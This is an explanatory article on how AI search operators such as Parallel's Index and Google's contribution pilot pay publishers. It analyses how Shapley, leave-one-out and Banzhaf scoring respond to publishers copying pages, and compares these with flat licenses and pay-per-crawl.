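If publishers are paid according to a score, they have a reason to change what they publish to raise that score. One company says it pays by Shapley value. Google runs a pilot that pays for contributions but has not disclosed how it measures them.

### Index and Google's pilot

Parallel Web Systems, which sells web search to developers of AI agents, launched a platform called Index on May 19, 2026. In its announcement, Parallel (2026) says it calculates compensation "by estimating each source's Shapley value", and that content earns more if it is hard to replace or if agents use it in valuable work. Any site owner can enter a domain name to see which queries the site answers and how often Parallel's agents refer to it. Fortune, which is also a member, reports that the launch partners included The Atlantic, the data provider PitchBook, the press-release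 distributor PR Newswire and several independent newsletters.

The announcement doesn't give a utility function, an estimation method or any payment figures. It describes the Shapley value as a source's "marginal contribution" to the agent's work, a phrase that fits leave-one-out error equally well. Agents can draw on hundreds of sources for one task, so Parallel can't be evaluating every coalition. It must either sample coalitions or, like MaxShapley, use a utility function that makes Shapley values faster to compute. Publishers can't tell which method it uses.

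In September, Davies and Guaglione (2026) reported in *Google rolls out pay-per-value AI licensing program to publishers* that Google's AI contribution pilot pays publishers whose content "significantly" contributes to answers in Gemini, AI Overviews and AI Mode. Participants see a monthly earnings figure in Search Console, Google's dashboard for website owners, but no explanation of how Google calculated it. Google has not said that it uses Shapley values.

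According to the help text reproduced in *Google Paying About 100 Publishers 0.1% Of Ad Revenue* (Schwartz, 2026), content qualifies for payment only if it influences the response while the model is generating it. Pages used to confirm facts afterward, or linked once the response is finished, earn nothing, so a citation is not enough to earn a payment.

Erickson, writing for Google in *Google's ongoing commitment to supporting the information ecosystem*, said the company was piloting partnerships with websites that make AI answers fresher and more factual. That stated purpose suggests a utility based on correctness, while the help text is closer to a measure of influence. Germain's spoof page about hot dogs would score high on influence but low on factuality. Google told Davies and Guaglione that the program was an early pilot to learn how best to reward high-quality content, so the company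 may not have settled on one measure.

The Information's *Google Is Paying About 100 Digital Publishers for AI Overviews* gave the first estimate of the pilot's size. Rijo (2026), in *Google pays about 100 publishers for AI answers, some under $1,000*, summarizes the reported payments:

| Participant | Reported earnings |
|---|---|
| One early participant | more than $1 million a year |
| One later participant | $50,000 to $60,000 so far |
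| Several smaller sites | less than $1,000 over several months |

Several small and midsize sites received payments of less than 0.1% of advertising revenue. Sites on niche subjects such as anime and gaming tended to earn more. That would be expected if Google rewarded content that is hard to replace, but it could also reflect what people ask about.

Participants complained that they didn't know how Google calculated the payments and that the amounts changed from month to month without explanation. Some variation would be normal even under a fixed formula, because people ask different questions each month and rivals publish new pages. A publisher who sees only the total can't tell whether it changed for these reasons or because the formula changed. Critics quoted by Davies and Guaglione called the program a "legal fig leaf". Several larger publishers have stayed out in the hope of a better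 offer.

Publishers' bargaining position may have weakened since then. *Judge Mehta dismisses Penske's Google AI Overviews antitrust suit* (Rijo, 2026) reported on October 2 that a court had rejected one publisher's case over the AI answers in Google's search results. Through a separate News AI pilot, Google pays news publications for content rights and delivery. MediaPost's *Google Pays News Publishers For Content, Expands AI Pilot* (2026) reported the pilot's expansion in October.

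### How copying changes the payments

In the three-source example, suppose A, B and C have different owners and each point earns a dollar. Paying by Shapley value gives the owners 3, 3 and 2 dollars. If A's owner then publishes a second copy of A, three pages name the author, and each gets a third of the 6 points for that fact. A's owner now earns 4 dollars instead of 3, and B's owner earns 2 instead of 3, although the answer is no better.

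With nine copies, A's owner would get 5.4 and B's owner only 0.6. If B's owner also published nine copies, each would get 3 again, but the corpus would contain 18 pages with the same fact. If the retriever fetches only three pages per question, copies of A and B could also push C out of the prompt, lowering the answer's score from 8 points to 6.

Leave-one-out pay gives owners no reason to copy their own pages. A scores 0 with or without a copy, and C's owner would lose all their pay by publishing a second copy of C as a separate source. But an owner can also lose pay when someone else copies their page. If a rival copies C, C's leave-one-out score falls from 2 to 0, and the rival's copy also scores 0. Under Shapley pay, C and the copy would get 1 each, so the rival would earn money from someone else's reporting.

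Copying could reduce a publisher's earnings even if the copier intends no harm. For example, other sites often reprint press releases, which could greatly reduce what a distributor such as PR Newswire earns from either score.

### Defenses against copying

An operator can merge duplicates before scoring, treat everything from one owner as a single source, or choose a score that doesn't reward replication. The table shows what A's owner and B each get when A's owner publishes one extra copy. C gets 2 in every row.

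| Rule | A's owner, before | B, before | A's owner, after | B, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley, each page a source | 3 | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| Merge copies and pay the first publisher (A) | 6 | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| Shapley, each owner a source | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Banzhaf, each page a source | 3 | 3 | 3 | 1.5 |
| Shapley, halved for every other page with the same content | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1 | 0.5 |

**Merging duplicates.** Merging A, its copy and B gives a single source worth 6 points, but the operator still has to decide how to divide them. An equal split between pages gives A's owner 4 again, so merging alone doesn't remove the reward for copying. Paying only the first publisher does remove it, and also protects C's owner from rivals. But if B's reporters established the author's name independently and published a day later, B's owner gets nothing. The operator also needs reliable publication dates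 and a way to recognize reworded copies.

Scoring by owner works well as a defense in the example and costs B nothing, but A's owner can evade it by registering a second website under another name. An operator who uses domain names to identify owners would also treat independent writers on a shared publishing platform as one source. Suppose A and B are two such writers, and a third site, D, also names the author. Scored separately, each of the three would get 2. If the operator treats A and B as one owner, they share 3 while D gets 3. Scoring by owner also doesn't stop a rival from copying C.

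**Replication-robust values** are scores under which a publisher never increases its total by copying its own page. The Banzhaf value has this property for exact copies that add nothing to each other. Two copies each get half of the original score, so the publisher's total stays the same. With $k$ copies, the total is $k/2^{k-1}$ times the original score, so a third copy reduces it by a quarter.

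B still loses half its score when A's owner makes the first copy. If the operator scales up the Banzhaf scores to pay out all 8 dollars, A's owner gets about 3.7 dollars, so copying is profitable again. Banzhaf scores keep copying unprofitable only if the operator leaves part of the money unspent.

The method in the last row of the table reduces a page's score for similarity to other pages. Copying then lowers the total for A's owner from 1.5 to 1. But B starts at 1.5 instead of 3, even before any copying, and ends at 0.5. An honest source loses income just because another source agrees with it, which is a poor incentive if the operator wants independent confirmation of important facts.

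### What economic models say about incentives

Publishers can also decline to take part. *Compensation Design* (Anagnostides, Bhawalkar and colleagues, 2026) studies a platform dividing a fixed budget among contributors. Each contributor has a private cost, such as the cost of reporting a story, and joins only if the payment covers it. The platform can measure the value $v(S)$ of any group $S$ of participants, but it doesn't know their costs.

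The researchers compare two rules. Shapley pay divides the budget in proportion to the participants' Shapley values. Marginal-contribution pay gives participant $i$

$$p_i(S) = B\,\frac{v(S) - v(S \setminus \{i\})}{v(S)},$$

where $B$ is the budget. This is leave-one-out error as a share of the total value, multiplied by the budget.

In the three-source example, suppose the budget is 8 dollars and each source costs 1 dollar to produce. Under Shapley pay, all three owners join, and the owners of A, B and C earn 3, 3 and 2 dollars. B's owner makes a profit of 2 dollars for work that adds nothing to the answer. Under marginal-contribution pay, the owners of A and B earn nothing if both take part, so one of them leaves. The other then earns 6 dollars and C's owner earns 2. The answer is just as good, and the dollar that would have been spent on duplicate work is saved.

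Paying publishers by marginal contribution rewards work that nobody else has duplicated, whereas paying them by Shapley value also supports a second source for the same fact. The second source looks wasteful here only because the utility function assigns no value to confirmation.

Anagnostides and colleagues prove that marginal-contribution pay always has a stable outcome, called a pure Nash equilibrium, in which no single contributor gains by joining or leaving. The proof uses one number for each group of participants,

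$$\Phi(S) = v(S) \prod_{i \in S}\left(1 - \frac{c_i}{B}\right),$$

where $c_i$ is the cost of contributor $i$. Joining is profitable exactly when

$$v(S) < v(S \cup \{i\})\left(1 - \frac{c_i}{B}\right),$$

which is also the condition for $\Phi$ to rise. The same holds for leaving. Every profitable move therefore increases $\Phi$, and because there are only finitely many groups, the moves must eventually stop. In the example, $\Phi$ is about 6.1 when C and one of the other two take part, and about 5.4 when all three do. Reaching a stable outcome can take a very large number of moves, however.

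The researchers constructed a case in which Shapley pay has no stable outcome, because some contributor always gains by joining or leaving. Publishers paid this way could keep entering and withdrawing indefinitely. The case doesn't show how often this would happen in practice.

They also compare the value of a stable outcome with the best group the budget could have covered if the platform had known everyone's costs. Let $\lambda$ be the largest single cost as a fraction of the budget. Under marginal-contribution pay, the best group is worth at most $(2-\lambda)/(1-\lambda)$ times as much as the stable one. With $\lambda = 0.1$, the platform gets at least 47% of the best possible value. No deterministic rule that ignores costs can guarantee more than 50%.

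Shapley pay does nearly as well as marginal-contribution pay when contributors adjust their choices over time with standard learning methods. Both rules then guarantee about half of the best value on average, provided each cost is small compared with the budget. The main advantages of marginal-contribution pay are therefore that it is simpler and always has a stable outcome.

The guarantees assume that adding a source never lowers the value and that sources have diminishing returns. The two documents about the weather in Savrak break the second assumption. Under marginal-contribution pay, the platform would owe each owner the entire budget, so it would owe twice what it has. Both rules pay nothing for one document alone, so neither owner has a reason to publish first.

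False pages violate the first assumption. The rules don't allow negative payments, so a harmful page that costs nothing to produce loses nothing by joining. Anagnostides and colleagues show that if costs can be zero and sources can do harm, no such rule guarantees any fixed fraction of the best possible value.

The researchers' main model covers only whether publishers take part, not how much work they do. A publisher with no competitors would get the whole budget under either rule, even for a single short article. To encourage more work, the researchers propose choosing a target value at random from a widely spaced scale and paying the full budget only if the publisher reaches that target. The guarantee still weakens in proportion to the logarithm of the number of possible articles.

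Chaimanowong (2026), in *Content Platform GenAI Regulation via Compensation*, warns that dividing a fund by the amount of content supplied can encourage creators to submit large volumes of generated material. In the model, creators on a platform can make something themselves at a cost or generate something for free. Without intervention, there is too much generated content on some subjects and too little content on others. Returning part of the platform's revenue to some creators can encourage more valuable human work and raise the platform's profit, without a tool for detecting AI content. The scheme also avoids the computation that Shapley values require. But the model concerns creators who compete for an audience, so the result may not apply to the documents behind an AI answer.

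### Flat licenses and payment per crawl

Most other ways of paying publishers don't measure contribution. *Prebid maps 4 AI payment models for publishers, from $0.001 a page* (Rijo, 2026) describes several, including direct contracts. One such contract, between OpenAI and News Corp, is reportedly worth more than $250 million over five years.

A flat fee gives the publisher a predictable income and no reason to copy its own pages during the contract, but also little reason to improve them before renewal. These contracts go mostly to the largest publishers. Parag Agrawal, who runs Parallel, which sells a competing product, told Fortune that fixed-price deals could shut out small publishers and AI startups.

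Under payment per crawl, an AI company pays each time its software fetches a page. Cloudflare, which handles web traffic for many sites, lets publishers set a price of $0.001 or more per fetch. A million fetches at the minimum price would bring in $1,000 before Cloudflare's share. Publishers can check each charge against their own server logs. Neither Index nor Google's pilot lets them check a contribution score this way. But an AI company that stores a page pays only once, no matter how many answers it later generates from its copy.

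Copying can be even more profitable under this system. If the crawler fetches both of A's copies, the owner's income doubles, whereas under Shapley pay it rises by a third. To avoid this, crawlers would have to recognize duplicates before fetching them. The price also doesn't depend on usefulness, so a page the model reads but doesn't use earns as much as one that supplies the whole answer.

Publishers may also negotiate together. Guaglione (2026), in *Yahoo becomes first licensee of ‘Spotify-like’ collective AI content licensing model*, reported on November 12 that Yahoo was the first company to license content for AI search from the Internet Licensing Collective. A collective license could give small publishers contracts they couldn't get alone. The members would still need a rule for dividing the money, and any rule based on contribution would have to account for copies.

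Contribution-based pay could earn a small publisher with distinctive reporting much more than a tenth of a cent per fetch, but the publisher needs a way to check the payments. An operator could disclose the utility function and let an independent auditor recompute a sample of payments from stored answers. Otherwise, a publisher whose income falls can't tell whether its work became less useful, a rival copied it, or the operator changed the formula.
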